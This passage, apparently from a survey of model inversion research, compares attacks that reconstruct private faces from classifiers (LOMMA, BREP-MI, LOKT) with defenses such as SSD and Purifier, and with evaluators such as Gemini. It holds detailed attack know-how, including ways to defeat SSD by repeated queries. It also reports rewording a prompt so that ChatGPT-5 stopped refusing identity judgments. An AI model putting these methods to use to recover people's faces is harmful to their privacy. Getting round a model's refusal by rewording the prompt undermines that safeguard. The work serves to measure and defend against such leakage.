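LOMMA also helped when the attacker had fewer or less suitable public images. When the public images came from FFHQ, it raised KED-MI's accuracy against an undefended classifier from 52.9% to 77.3%. With only a tenth of the usual CelebA public images, it raised KED-MI's accuracy against another classifier from 58.3% to 74.4%, below the 81.4% that plain KED-MI reached with the full set.

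### Later tests and the choice of loss

Qiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on an undefended FaceScrub classifier, with FFHQ as the public data. At 64 by 64 pixels, LOMMA raised GMI's attack accuracy from 15.3% to 55.7% and KED-MI's from 40.4% to 71.1%. Distance measured with FaceNet, a different network from the evaluator, also improved, falling from 1.30 to 0.95 for GMI and from 1.00 to 0.76 for KED-MI.

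The evidence is weaker at 224 by 224 pixels. On FaceScrub, LOMMA raised KED-MI's attack accuracy from 25.2% to 62.7%, but participants in the MIBench survey chose 8.4% of KED-MI's images without LOMMA and 8.3% with it. Participants picked only the three best likenesses from several attacks, so the survey may have missed improvements among the weaker attacks. On a CelebA classifier, LOMMA raised KED-MI's accuracy only from 17.4% to 22.2%, and FaceNet distance got worse. Surrogates can help the search avoid some bad images, but the generator still limits how good the images can be.

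LOMMA both changes the loss and adds surrogates. Qiu and colleagues separated the two effects by running PPA with four losses, with and without three surrogates, against an undefended ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub. One of the four, the max-margin loss, comes from PLG-MI.

| Loss | Attack accuracy, target only | Attack accuracy, with surrogates | FaceNet distance, target only | FaceNet distance, with surrogates |
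|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.9% | 94.6% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Max-margin | 81.2% | 91.8% | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Logit | 88.6% | 94.5% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Poincaré | 91.3% | 90.1% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Surrogates raised attack accuracy by almost 18 points with the cross-entropy loss but did not raise it with the Poincaré loss, PPA's default. The small drop in accuracy with the Poincaré loss is within the reported error, though FaceNet distance also got slightly worse. The choice of loss changed attack accuracy by up to 14 points when the attack used only the target model, but by at most five points when it used surrogates.

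Qiu and colleagues do not explain why the Poincaré loss gained nothing. One possible reason is that the surrogate's raw scores are offset from the target's. This can happen if the surrogate learns only to match probabilities, because adding the same number to all of a model's raw scores does not change its probabilities. The offset does not affect cross-entropy or the max-margin loss, but it does affect the Poincaré loss, which divides each score by the sum of all the scores' absolute values. The offset cannot be the whole explanation, since the logit loss is also sensitive to it and still gained six points.

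A tester who adds surrogates to PPA without changing its loss could wrongly conclude that surrogates are useless. Smith and colleagues used cross-entropy losses but no surrogates. Adding surrogates might make their attacks even stronger, but the MIBench comparison covers only an undefended model, so it doesn't show whether they would.

### Surrogates in black-box attacks

An attacker who sees only output scores has a stronger reason to build a surrogate, because the surrogate supplies gradients that the target does not. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate to train an inversion network to reconstruct a photograph from the target's output scores for it. Unlike GMI or PPA, this attack can produce a different reconstruction for each photograph of the same person.

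Earlier inversion networks learned by minimizing the average squared pixel error. Zhou and colleagues argue that this favors backgrounds and other areas where pixels vary widely, at the expense of the subtler details that identify a person. They make two changes:

1. They add a loss that is low when a classifier gives the reconstruction the same scores as the original. The attacker cannot compute gradients through the target, so a distilled surrogate takes its place.
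2. They add adversarial examples to the training images. The attacker makes small random changes to a public photograph and keeps those that lower the scores of its highest-scoring classes, until other classes have replaced them all. The inversion network then has to reconstruct two nearly identical photographs from very different scores, which should teach it the details that affect classification.

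The test used a classifier for 100 people from FaceScrub, with photographs of 100 other people as public data. The target, the surrogate and the evaluator all had different architectures. Attack accuracy rose from 12.4% to 20.4% with the first change and to 31.7% with both, while pixel error increased slightly. Making the adversarial examples on the target takes many queries, but the attacker can make them on the surrogate instead. In one comparison, using the surrogate lowered attack accuracy only from 34.9% to 33.3%.

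The experiments also show that a reconstruction can overfit to a surrogate. An evaluator with four convolutional layers recognized 29.5% of the faces when the surrogate was a ResNet-18, and 65.7% when the surrogate had the same architecture as the evaluator. A VGG-11 evaluator recognized 31.8% in both cases, so the apparent improvement did not transfer to a different network. This supports LOMMA's use of several dissimilar surrogates.

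Zhou and colleagues also say that defenses that weaken the link between a classifier's inputs and outputs would fail against their attack, because adversarial examples let the attacker explore that link directly. They did not test this, and the only defense they tested was adversarial training on handwritten digits, which reduced leakage in some settings and increased it in others.

### Would surrogates get around spoiled gradients?

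Surrogates seem well suited to attacking defenses that make the target's gradients less useful. A surrogate is trained to match the target's outputs rather than copy its weights, so the attacker can give it the skip connections that RoLSS removes and leave out MID's noisy layer. Distillation over thousands of images should also average out much of MID's noise.

The NegLS study offers some indirect support for surrogate-guided attacks, since PPA kept most of its accuracy when an undefended model replaced the defended one in the optimization. But that undefended model was trained on the private photographs, while a surrogate is trained only on the defended model's responses to photographs of other people.

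A surrogate trained on the target's outputs may inherit the effects of the defense. A model trained with negative label smoothing (NegLS) is so confident that, given a photo of a stranger, it may assign nearly all the probability to one person instead of spreading it over everyone the stranger resembles. The surrogate would then learn less about which people look alike, and might become overconfident too. A white-box attacker could soften the outputs by dividing the raw scores by a constant before distillation, but no surrogate can recover details that no longer affect the target's outputs.

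The effect of decoys on these attacks probably depends on whether the attacker's public images reveal them. In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen (2024) plant triggers in the target model as decoys. A surrogate trained on ordinary public faces, which lack these triggers, might not learn to respond to them. An image containing a trigger would then score well on the target but badly on the surrogates. Liu and Chen also describe an older method, Data-Centric Defense, that labels images from an unrelated class as the protected person. If the attacker's public images resemble that class, the surrogates would learn the same wrong label. Liu and Chen tested LOMMA, among other attacks, against Trap-MID, but LOMMA also changes the loss, so the surrogates' contribution cannot be isolated from its overall score.

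The BiDO experiment separates the effect of the surrogates from that of the logit loss. Surrogates alone added 33 points to GMI's accuracy on the undefended model but only 19 on the BiDO model. For KED-MI, they added 8 and 6.5 points. The logit loss helped at least as much on the defended model as on the undefended one. One would expect this pattern if surrogates inherit part of a defense, but the BiDO model's lower test accuracy could also make its outputs less informative. BiDO aims mainly to remove image details, so the result is weak evidence about NegLS or RoLSS.

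A surrogate that inherits the target's defense may not always hurt the attacker. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) studies adversarial examples built on one model and used against another. Against defended targets, examples built on defended surrogates worked better on average than those built on undefended ones, although two attacks showed the reverse on ImageNet. A surrogate's similarity to the target can thus matter more than its lack of a defense. This is only an analogy for model inversion, because fooling a classifier is a different task from reconstructing a face.

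A direct test would attack the same NegLS or RoLSS model using the target alone, the surrogates alone and both together, with the same loss each time. LOMMA always includes the target's loss in the average, so an unreliable gradient from the target can still disturb the search. The logit loss could make this worse for NegLS, whose training pushes logits very high, so the target's term might outweigh the surrogates' terms.

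## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Many online services return only a name for each photograph, with no scores. Two attacks, BREP-MI and LOKT, reconstruct faces from these names alone. They are also a useful test of defenses that leave the model unchanged and alter only the scores it returns.

### Defenses that change the model's answers

An inference-time defense is a filter between the trained model and its users. The developer does not have to retrain anything.

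*Purifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such a filter, designed against membership inference. A classifier is usually more confident about photographs from its training set than about new ones, so a "confidence reformer" rewrites each list of scores to look like the scores the model gives to new photographs. The model also labels its training photographs more accurately, and a "label swapper" hides this by returning the second most likely person instead of the first for a fixed random share of them. On FaceScrub, the classifier got 100% of its training photographs right and 77.7% of new ones, so the swapper changes about 22% of the training labels.

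Yang and colleagues also tested Purifier against an inversion network that reconstructs a photograph from the model's scores for it. Purifier raised the average squared pixel error from 0.0114 to 0.0454, while returning only the top label raised it to 0.0420. Purifier therefore removed nearly everything that the scores had revealed beyond the label, but an attacker could still see the label.

*Stealthy Shield Defense* (SSD) goes further. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Shield Defense*, try to minimize the conditional mutual information between the photograph $X$ and the predicted label $\hat{Y}$, given the true label $Y$:

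$$I(X;\hat{Y} \mid Y) = I(X;\hat{Y}) - I(\hat{Y};Y)$$

This measures how much the output still reveals about a particular photograph once the person's identity is known. If every photograph of Alice produced the same output, this quantity would be zero for her class. SSD's penalty should reduce accuracy less than MID's, which covers only the first term on the right-hand side, because SSD also rewards outputs that agree with the true label.

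For each submitted image $x$, SSD does the following:

1. It draws a class $y$ at random, with probability proportional to $e^{f_y(x)/T}$. Here $f_y(x)$ is the model's probability for class $y$, and the temperature $T$ controls how random the draw is.
2. It looks up $q_y$, the model's average output for validation photographs of that class.
3. It moves the model's output toward $q_y$ as far as a distortion bound allows, and returns the result.

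The third step solves

$$\min_p \; \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q_y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p - f(x) \rVert_1 \le \varepsilon\, H(f(x))$$

where KL measures how different two sets of probabilities are. $H$ is the entropy of the original output, which is low when the model is confident and high when it spreads its probability over many people. SSD therefore barely changes confident answers but can completely rewrite uncertain ones. It adds between 2.5% and 7.4% to the model's computing time.

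### Two ways around a filter

An attacker who has the weights can run the model without the filter, so Qiu and colleagues treat inference-time defenses as invalid against white-box attacks.

An attacker without the weights can get around any filter that leaves the top label unchanged by ignoring the scores and using only that label. Purifier's label swapper does not prevent this, because it only acts on stored training photographs and very close matches. A face from the attacker's generator will nearly always keep its original label. However, Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that learn what a class looks like by watching how the outputs change.

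Membership inference research had already run into the same problem. An early version of Purifier, in *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (2020), lacked a label swapper and barely affected an attack that used only labels. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a similar failure for HAMP, a defense that hides the model's confidence. The attacker submits 18 shifted or mirrored copies of a photograph and records which ones the model labels correctly. The attack identified 28.5% of the training examples tested while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the examples outside the training set.

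SSD is harder to get around because it can change the top label of any image, including one that the attacker has just generated.

### BREP-MI

*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced BREP-MI, the first label-only model inversion attack. It assumes that a typical image of a person lies far from the boundary of the region that the model assigns to that person. The attacker cannot see how confident the model is, but can estimate how far an image is from the boundary by changing the image and checking whether the label changes.

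The attacker first generates random faces until the target model assigns one to the target person. This face usually looks nothing like them. The attacker then picks $N$ random points on a sphere of radius $R$ around its latent vector $z$, generates a face from each, and asks the model for the labels. The labels give a direction:

$$\hat{g}(z, R) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi(z + R u_n)\, u_n$$

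Each $u_n$ is a random direction of length 1. $\Phi$ is 0 if the model still predicts the target person and −1 if it predicts someone else. The sum therefore points away from the faces the model classified as other people.

Suppose the latent space has only two dimensions and the attacker tests one point in each compass direction. If the model labels only the eastern point as another person, the average points west, so the attacker moves $z$ a short distance west. If that takes the face out of the target class, they undo the step and sample new points. Once the model labels every sampled point on the sphere as the target, they multiply the radius by 1.3 and repeat the process. The attack ends after 1,000 rounds without an increase in radius, and the attacker keeps the center of the largest sphere that fit inside the class. Kahla and colleagues used 32 points per sphere and a starting radius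 of 2.

For a linear classifier, the expected direction provably approaches the true gradient of the gap between the target's score and the highest competing score as the radius grows. For a deep network, very large spheres make the estimate worse because the decision boundary curves. In an attack on 300 people from a CelebA classifier, 23% of reconstructions succeeded at radius 2 and 80% at radius 12.6, but only 60% of the few that reached radius 21.2 succeeded. The attacker cannot tell when to stop without an evaluator, but with the standard stopping rule, 75.7% of reconstructions still succeeded overall.

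With full access to the same classifier's weights, KED-MI reached 82% and GMI reached 32%. A black-box attack that used the scores reached only 1.7%. An attacker with scores can always ignore them and use only the label, so the low figure was a sign that the existing black-box attack was weak.

### LOKT

LOKT, from the team behind LOMMA, uses the target's predicted labels to build surrogate models that supply gradients. LOMMA distills its surrogates from the target's full output, but a label-only attacker gets only one label per image.

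In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) found that the obvious approach, training a surrogate on public photographs labeled by the target model, works badly. Some private people resemble very few public faces, so the surrogate has hardly any training examples of them. An attack on such a surrogate succeeded 5.9% of the time, or 9.6% when the researchers added altered copies of photographs to balance the classes.

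LOKT generates the missing examples. The attacker trains a conditional GAN, as in PLG-MI, but adds a classifier to the discriminator. In each round of training:

1. The generator produces a face that is meant to resemble person $y$.
2. The target model names the person it sees, $\tilde{y}$, who may be someone else.
3. The classifier learns to give the same answer, $\tilde{y}$, while the rest of the discriminator trains as usual.
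4. The generator learns to produce realistic faces that the classifier assigns to the intended person, $y$.

The last step uses gradients from the attacker's own classifier, since the target model provides none. As the generator improves, it produces more faces for people who were rare at the start. With this training, the same attack succeeded 42.1% of the time.

The attacker can use the GAN's classifier as the surrogate, or use the target model to label another 500,000 generated faces and train new surrogates on them. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results with three DenseNets, which they attacked with PLG-MI using the generator they had already trained.

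Surrogates trained only on predicted labels can guide a search for faces that the target classifies confidently. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the order in which networks learn. A network first learns the simple patterns that many examples share, such as a person's typical features, and fits ambiguous examples later. The surrogate therefore becomes confident about typical faces first, and the target tends to be confident about the same ones. In their measurements, few generated faces scored highly on the surrogate but poorly on the target.

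On a CelebA classifier with public images from the same dataset, LOKT reached 93.9% attack accuracy and BREP-MI reached 73.9%. With FFHQ as the public data, LOKT reached 62.1% and BREP-MI reached 43.0%.

### The number of queries

Nguyen and colleagues also counted the queries to the target model in their CelebA tests, in millions:

| Target model | LOKT, GAN classifier only | LOKT, new surrogates | BREP-MI |
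|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended FaceNet64 | 12.16 | 12.66 | 17.98 |
| Undefended VGG-16 | 12.16 | 12.66 | 18.12 |
| BiDO | 12.16 | 12.66 | 18.39 |
| MID | 12.16 | 12.66 | 18.25 |

If the attack targeted 300 people, as in the original setup, BREP-MI used about 60,000 queries per person. Kahla and colleagues had reported 10,000 to 16,000 for a representative image. The higher figure probably includes the search for a starting face and the last 1,000 rounds, which alone take about 32,000 queries.

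LOKT needs about 30% fewer queries than BREP-MI in this comparison, but nearly all of them go into training, which covers every person in the model at once. BREP-MI starts again for each person. At these rates, LOKT needs fewer queries only when the attacker targets more than about 210 people. To target one person, it needs roughly 200 times as many as BREP-MI.

A service can limit queries or ban users who send too many. At a limit of ten queries a second, LOKT would take about two weeks. These limits are useless if the model's weights leak, because an attacker can then run either attack without restriction.

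### Low and high resolution

Qiu and colleagues ran both attacks on undefended FaceScrub classifiers, with FFHQ as the public data. At 64 by 64 pixels, attack accuracy was 83.4% for LOKT and 35.4% for BREP-MI. At 224 by 224 pixels, LOKT's accuracy fell to 32.8%, while BREP-MI's stayed about the same at 34.2%.

The generator probably explains most of LOKT's decline. The attacker has to train it from scratch with the target's labels, and its images were much less realistic at the higher resolution, where FID rose from 72 to 128. FaceNet distance also rose, from 0.69 to 1.12. In the user study, participants picked 6% of LOKT's high-resolution images and 3% of BREP-MI's as close likenesses, compared with 56% of PPA's. Label-only attacks are therefore a weaker threat at high resolution, but this may change if attackers combine them with StyleGAN2.

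### Results on defended models

LOKT was tested against two training-time defenses, BiDO and MID. Against a BiDO model, LOKT's attack accuracy was 60.7% and BREP-MI's was 37.4%. Against an MID model, LOKT's was 60.3% and BREP-MI's was 39.2%. LOKT was more accurate against each defended model than BREP-MI was against an undefended VGG-16 (57.4%).

Zhuang and colleagues compared more defenses at 64 by 64 pixels, with FFHQ as the public data. They attacked 100 people per model and tuned the defenses so that the defended models had similar accuracy on validation photographs. They tested Purifier only on CelebA. The table shows results for IR-152, a variant of ResNet-152.

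| Defense | CelebA, test accuracy | CelebA, BREP-MI | CelebA, LOKT | FaceScrub, test accuracy | FaceScrub, BREP-MI | FaceScrub, LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 26.8% | 50.2% | 98.2% | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| MID | 86.8% | 20.8% | 32.4% | 95.5% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| BiDO | 86.6% | 11.4% | 30.8% | 95.3% | 33.6% | 82.2% |
| NegLS | 86.9% | 19.4% | 33.6% | 95.6% | 36.0% | 84.8% |
| TL-DMI | 86.5% | 20.2% | 43.0% | 95.8% | 30.4% | 91.6% |
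| Purifier | 84.5% | 22.8% | 40.2% | – | – | – |
| SSD | 87.1% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 97.0% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

On FaceScrub, LOKT worked about as well against TL-DMI as against no defense, and NegLS lowered LOKT's accuracy by only five points, though these were the two strongest defenses against standard PPA. LOKT uses neither the target's gradients nor its confidence scores, so the overconfidence that NegLS produces doesn't affect it. Testing with BREP-MI alone would have made both defenses look considerably better.

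Label-only attacks can also test models that have no usable gradients. Quantization stores a network's numbers at lower precision, and this rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that PLG-MI had no usable gradient on quantized palm-recognition classifiers. As with thermometer encoding, that failure is little evidence of protection, because a missing gradient does not affect an attack that needs only the predicted label.

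Results for Purifier show that changing only a model's scores does little against label-only attacks. On CelebA, Purifier cut the attack accuracy of Mirror, a black-box attack that uses the scores, from 18.0% to 3.6%. It cut that of BREP-MI, which sees only the label, from 26.8% to 22.8%, and the defended model's lower test accuracy could explain this smaller drop.

SSD was the only defense that stopped most reconstructions in both label-only attacks. It did less well on a VGG-16 trained on FaceScrub, where LOKT still had an attack accuracy of 24.0%, compared with 75.8% without a defense. It was also weaker against Mirror on the FaceScrub IR-152, where it reduced attack accuracy from 55.2% to 32.2%. BiDO, which was not designed specifically for black-box attacks, reduced accuracy to 34.4%.

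Qiu and colleagues also found SSD especially effective against black-box and label-only attacks, and concluded that defending at inference time works better than defending during training. That conclusion can only apply to attackers who don't have the model's weights. Their results are not independent support for SSD, because the two papers share several authors and Zhuang and colleagues ran their experiments in the MIBench toolbox.

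More recent work has tried to reduce the number of queries. *From Head to Tail* (2025) presents SMILE, a black-box attack that starts from about 2,500 samples, though it uses the model's scores. It recognizably reconstructed 20% to 31% of the people it targeted in models defended with BiDO, NegLS or TL-DMI, while white-box PPA reached 59% to 90% on the same models. MID's random layer changes the model's answers from one query to the next, which kept SMILE's gradient-free search from converging. The researchers skipped the search for MID and used only a surrogate model, which gave 29% on one network and 6% on another. The percentages suggest that they attacked only 49 people per model, so small differences mean little.

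### Why SSD works, and when it might not

SSD resists label-only attacks because it often returns the wrong name for images the model is uncertain about. We can calculate how often from its published settings for the FaceScrub IR-152 ($T = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$) if we assume for simplicity that the model spreads the probability it doesn't give to its top prediction evenly over the other 529 people.

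When the model assigns a real photograph to the right person with probability 0.99, SSD draws that person about 97% of the time. A wrong draw doesn't change the top label, because the entropy is only 0.12 and the distortion bound therefore lets SSD move only about 3 percentage points of probability to someone else.

When a generated face has a top probability of 0.5, SSD draws the most likely person only 22% of the time. The entropy is 3.8, and the bound is so loose that SSD can move almost all the probability to whomever it draws. The attacker therefore gets a more or less random name nearly four times out of five.

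SSD's random labels are particularly damaging to BREP-MI, which enlarges its sphere only if all 32 points get the target's label. Even if the model assigns each of those faces to the target with probability 0.8, SSD returns the target's label about 85% of the time, so the chance of getting it for all 32 is about 0.5%. LOKT also becomes less effective because its surrogates are trained on the same random labels. Zhuang and colleagues confirmed the role of the random draw by varying the temperature. Higher temperatures made the draw more random and protected better against BREP-MI, but reduced test accuracy.

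*Robust Privacy* (2026) also proposes a defense that targets the signal BREP-MI follows, but without returning misleading names. It aims to give every image in a small neighborhood the same label, so that an attacker learns nothing by comparing labels within that neighborhood.

SSD's dependence on uncertainty is also a weakness, since SSD can do very little when the model is confident about the attacker's images. Combining SSD with NegLS could therefore backfire, because NegLS makes models overconfident.

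An attacker could also exploit the random draw by submitting the same image many times and counting the answers. Zhuang and colleagues discuss this adaptive attack but did not test it. In the example with a top probability of 0.5, 20 copies would return the model's real answer about four times, and hardly any other name more than once. Each label would take 20 times as many queries, but the attack would largely undo the protection. Zhuang and colleagues propose computing the random seed from the image itself, so that identical images get identical answers. A special hash function could extend this to slightly altered copies.

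Even with that fix, an attacker could adapt BREP-MI without repeating any image by testing many more points per round and enlarging the sphere when most of them, rather than all, get the target's name. Random wrong names are about equally likely in every direction, so they should largely cancel out in the average, while the real boundary consistently moves the search in the same direction. The published results for SSD use the standard BREP-MI and LOKT attacks, so they don't show how well SSD would withstand this change.

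## How the choice of evaluator changes the measured leakage

The evaluator is trained for the same task on the same private photographs as the target model, so both may misclassify the same image as a given person. An attack could then score well with images that don't resemble that person. Some of the leakage reported so far, and some of the gains from retuned attacks, could therefore be measurement error.

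### How a reconstruction can fool two classifiers

In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the designers of TL-DMI and RoLSS, compare failed reconstructions to Type I adversarial examples. These are images changed so much that a person would label them differently, though the classifier's label stays the same. In Type II, the more familiar kind, a change too small for a person to notice changes the classifier's label.

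Let $x$ be a private photograph of person $c$, $\hat{x}$ a reconstruction, $f$ the target model, and $h$ an ideal observer who always recognizes people correctly. The reconstruction is a false positive if

$$f(\hat{x}) = f(x) = c \quad \text{and} \quad h(\hat{x}) \neq h(x)$$

The definition of a Type I adversarial example has the same form. This match is weak evidence by itself, because any image that the model wrongly assigns to person $c$ satisfies both conditions. Such images inflate attack accuracy only if the evaluator makes the same mistake. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks that learned the same task from similar data, so Ho and colleagues tested whether failed reconstructions transfer too.

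One study ran PPA against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub and collected the reconstructions that did not show the target. As a control, it assigned random FaceScrub names to an equal number of FFHQ portraits. The standard evaluator, an Inception-v3 network, classified 89.04% of the failed reconstructions as the targeted person, but only 0.94% of the portraits as the person they were named after. MaxViT, an evaluator with a very different architecture, did so for 73.95% of the failed reconstructions and 0.22% of the portraits. For PLG-MI on CelebA, the corresponding figures were 97.55% and zero.

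The experiment shows that failed reconstructions contain features that both classifiers associate with the target, but not that these features are invisible to people. A reconstruction might have the target's jaw and hairline but the wrong eyes, making it a poor likeness that still resembles the target more than a random stranger does. A stricter control would use real strangers whom the target model misclassifies as the target person.

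### A multimodal language model as the evaluator

Ho and colleagues propose replacing the evaluator with a multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text and did not learn to classify these particular people. They use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each query, they show the model the reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target and ask whether the reconstruction shows the same person. They instruct the model to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, and to answer only yes or no. Attack accuracy is the share of yes answers.

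On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini classified 93.8% of matching pairs and 4.4% of non-matching pairs as matches. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the queries, but it did about as well as Gemini once the researchers removed the wording about identity from the prompt. For the PPA attack on ResNet-18, Gemini 2.0 accepted 28.4% of the reconstructions and the newer Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.1%. Rewording the question had a larger effect, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across three wordings.

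Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs, so Ho and colleagues also compared Gemini with people. Four participants rated each of 300 reconstructions from five attacks, and the researchers kept the 215 images on which at least three of the four agreed. Gemini accepted 95.2% of the images that people recognized as the target and 22.9% of those they did not. It therefore erred more often by accepting images that people rejected than by rejecting images that people accepted.

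A separate comparison with human judgment gives false-positive rates of 15.1% for Gemini and 43.7% for the standard evaluator. The paper does not explain why Gemini's rate is lower here than the 22.9% in the first comparison. In both comparisons, Gemini is closer to human judgment than the standard evaluator, at least for images on which people agree. The comparisons are weaker evidence about borderline likenesses, because the researchers dropped 85 of the 300 images for lack of agreement.

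### What the false-positive rates mean

Ho and colleagues rescored 27 combinations of attack, dataset and target model, 23 of them without a defense. This table shows seven of those 23. The last two columns give the share of reconstructions that the standard evaluator accepted, first among those Gemini rejected (the false-positive rate) and then among those Gemini accepted.

| Attack, private data and public data | Attack accuracy, standard evaluator | Attack accuracy, Gemini | Accepted among Gemini's "no" | Accepted among Gemini's "yes" |
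|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub (ResNet-18), FFHQ | 91.4% | 28.4% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| PPA, FaceScrub (MobileNet-V2), FFHQ | 83.4% | 47.2% | 80.4% | 86.7% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub (ResNet-18), FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub (ResNet-18), MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% | 90.9% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA (VGG-16), CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| KED-MI, CelebA (VGG-16), FFHQ | 42.5% | 38.1% | 41.3% | 44.3% |
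| PPA, Stanford Dogs (ResNeSt-101), AFHQ dogs | 82.0% | 74.6% | 61.1% | 89.1% |

The false-positive rate is the share of images rejected by Gemini that the standard evaluator accepted, which differs from the share of reported successes that are false. PLG-MI has the highest false-positive rate, 99.5%, but Gemini rejected 26% of its images, so about a quarter of its reported successes are false by Gemini's standard. PPA on ResNet-18 has a lower false-positive rate, 90.1%, but Gemini rejected far more of its images, so about 71% of its reported successes are false by the same standard.

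In most rows, the last two columns are nearly equal, meaning the standard evaluator accepted images at about the same rate whether or not Gemini detected a likeness. Its result for a single face is therefore almost no help in predicting Gemini's, and a high false-positive rate mostly reflects high attack accuracy. The dog classifier is a partial exception, perhaps because a breed is easier to recognize than an individual.

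These rates were calculated using Gemini's answers as the ground truth. With human answers as the reference instead, the standard evaluator's false-positive rate was 43.7%, lower than the Gemini-based rate in 22 of the 23 undefended combinations. The human sample was small and excluded the ambiguous images, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that using Gemini as the reference may overstate the standard evaluator's errors.

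The choice of evaluator also changes some comparisons between target models and between attacks. Under the standard evaluator, PPA recovered more from ResNet-18 than from MobileNet-V2, but under Gemini it recovered far more from MobileNet-V2. LOMMA, the attack that adds surrogates and a logit loss, keeps part of its advantage under Gemini. With FFHQ as the public data, it raised KED-MI's accuracy on a VGG-16 by 21 points under the standard evaluator and by 17 under Gemini. On an IR-152, the gains were 26 and 7 points.

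IF-GMI's result with MetFaces, a dataset of faces from artworks, affects earlier conclusions the most. In MIBench, IF-GMI worked almost as well with MetFaces as with photographs, but Gemini accepted only 1.6% of the MetFaces-based reconstructions from a FaceScrub model. Gemini may have rejected some likenesses because they looked painted, and the FaceNet distance in MIBench indicated a fairly close match. Even so, the MIBench result is now weaker evidence that an attacker can succeed without suitable photographs.

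### Defended models under the new evaluator

The other four combinations are defended models, which Ho and colleagues attacked with standard PPA rather than a version adapted to the defense. All the models are ResNet-101 classifiers trained on FaceScrub.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, standard evaluator | Attack accuracy, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.9% | 84.7% | 28.7% |
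| TL-DMI | 92.5% | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| RoLSS | 93.0% | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Two-stage training | 94.2% | 42.5% | 18.4% |
| NegLS | 92.2% | 16.6% | 10.5% |

TL-DMI cut the number of successful reconstructions by 60% when measured by the standard evaluator, but by only 13% when measured by Gemini. With Gemini, the difference from the undefended model is 3.6 points, about as large as the variation from rewording the question put to Gemini. Switching to Gemini also moves RoLSS and two-stage training ahead of TL-DMI. NegLS looks best under both evaluators, though its lead shrinks from 68 points to 18.

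Ho and colleagues suggest that these defenses make the target model less similar to the evaluator, so fewer false positives transfer. TL-DMI freezes the early layers after public training, whereas all of the evaluator's layers are trained on the private photographs. NegLS changes the direction of the target's gradients. RoLSS removes skip connections, which earlier research found to help adversarial examples transfer. If this explanation is right, a defense can lower attack accuracy by making reconstructions less likely to fool the evaluator, even if they resemble the person almost as much as before.

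The explanation fits the TL-DMI result well, but Ho and colleagues did not test it separately. They also measured 42.5% attack accuracy against two-stage training with the standard evaluator, while the RoLSS paper reported 77.3% for the same architecture, dataset, and test accuracy. This discrepancy is unexplained, so the exact ranking of the defenses is uncertain.

### An adversarially trained evaluator

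Smith and colleagues used the usual kind of evaluator but trained it differently. Their reasoning builds on the distinction between robust and non-robust features, which Torp and colleagues apply to model inversion. Robust features, such as the shape of a face, survive small changes to the pixels and tend to be visible. Non-robust features also help a classifier tell people apart, but they are imperceptible and a tiny change can destroy them. A generator may reproduce non-robust features, and an ordinary evaluator may then recognize a person whom no human could.

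Smith and colleagues therefore trained a second Inception-v3 on photographs with worst-case changes of up to about 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. This pushes the network to rely on robust features. On real test photographs, the robust evaluator was right 93.3% of the time on FaceScrub and 83.4% on CelebA, compared with 96.9% and 91.2% for the standard one. The researchers then scored the same saved images from standard PPA with both. These are the results for ResNet-152 models:

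| Target model | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, robust | CelebA, standard | CelebA, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 51.8% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 49.4% | 36.2% | 38.7% |
| RoLSS | 47.4% | 47.0% | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 34.3% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 23.2% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| MID | 39.1% | 21.9% | 47.4% | 44.1% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% | 31.1% |
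| NegLS | 10.5% | 6.9% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| MixUp | 48.8% | 33.1% | 25.6% | 29.4% |
| Weaker adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% | 41.5% | 71.3% |
| Stronger adversarial training | 43.0% | 90.1% | 26.6% | 73.4% |

On FaceScrub, switching from the standard evaluator to the robust one lowered the undefended model's score by 36 points but barely changed RoLSS's, which eliminated RoLSS's 35-point advantage over no defense. The undefended score also fell with Gemini as the evaluator, which supports the view that the standard evaluator overstates what PPA recovers from undefended FaceScrub models.

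Replacing the standard evaluator raised the undefended model's score slightly on CelebA. It raised the scores of adversarially trained models sharply on both datasets, and the strongest of these models went from 43.0% to 90.1% on FaceScrub. Smith and colleagues conclude that the standard evaluator understates leakage when the target model relies on visible features.

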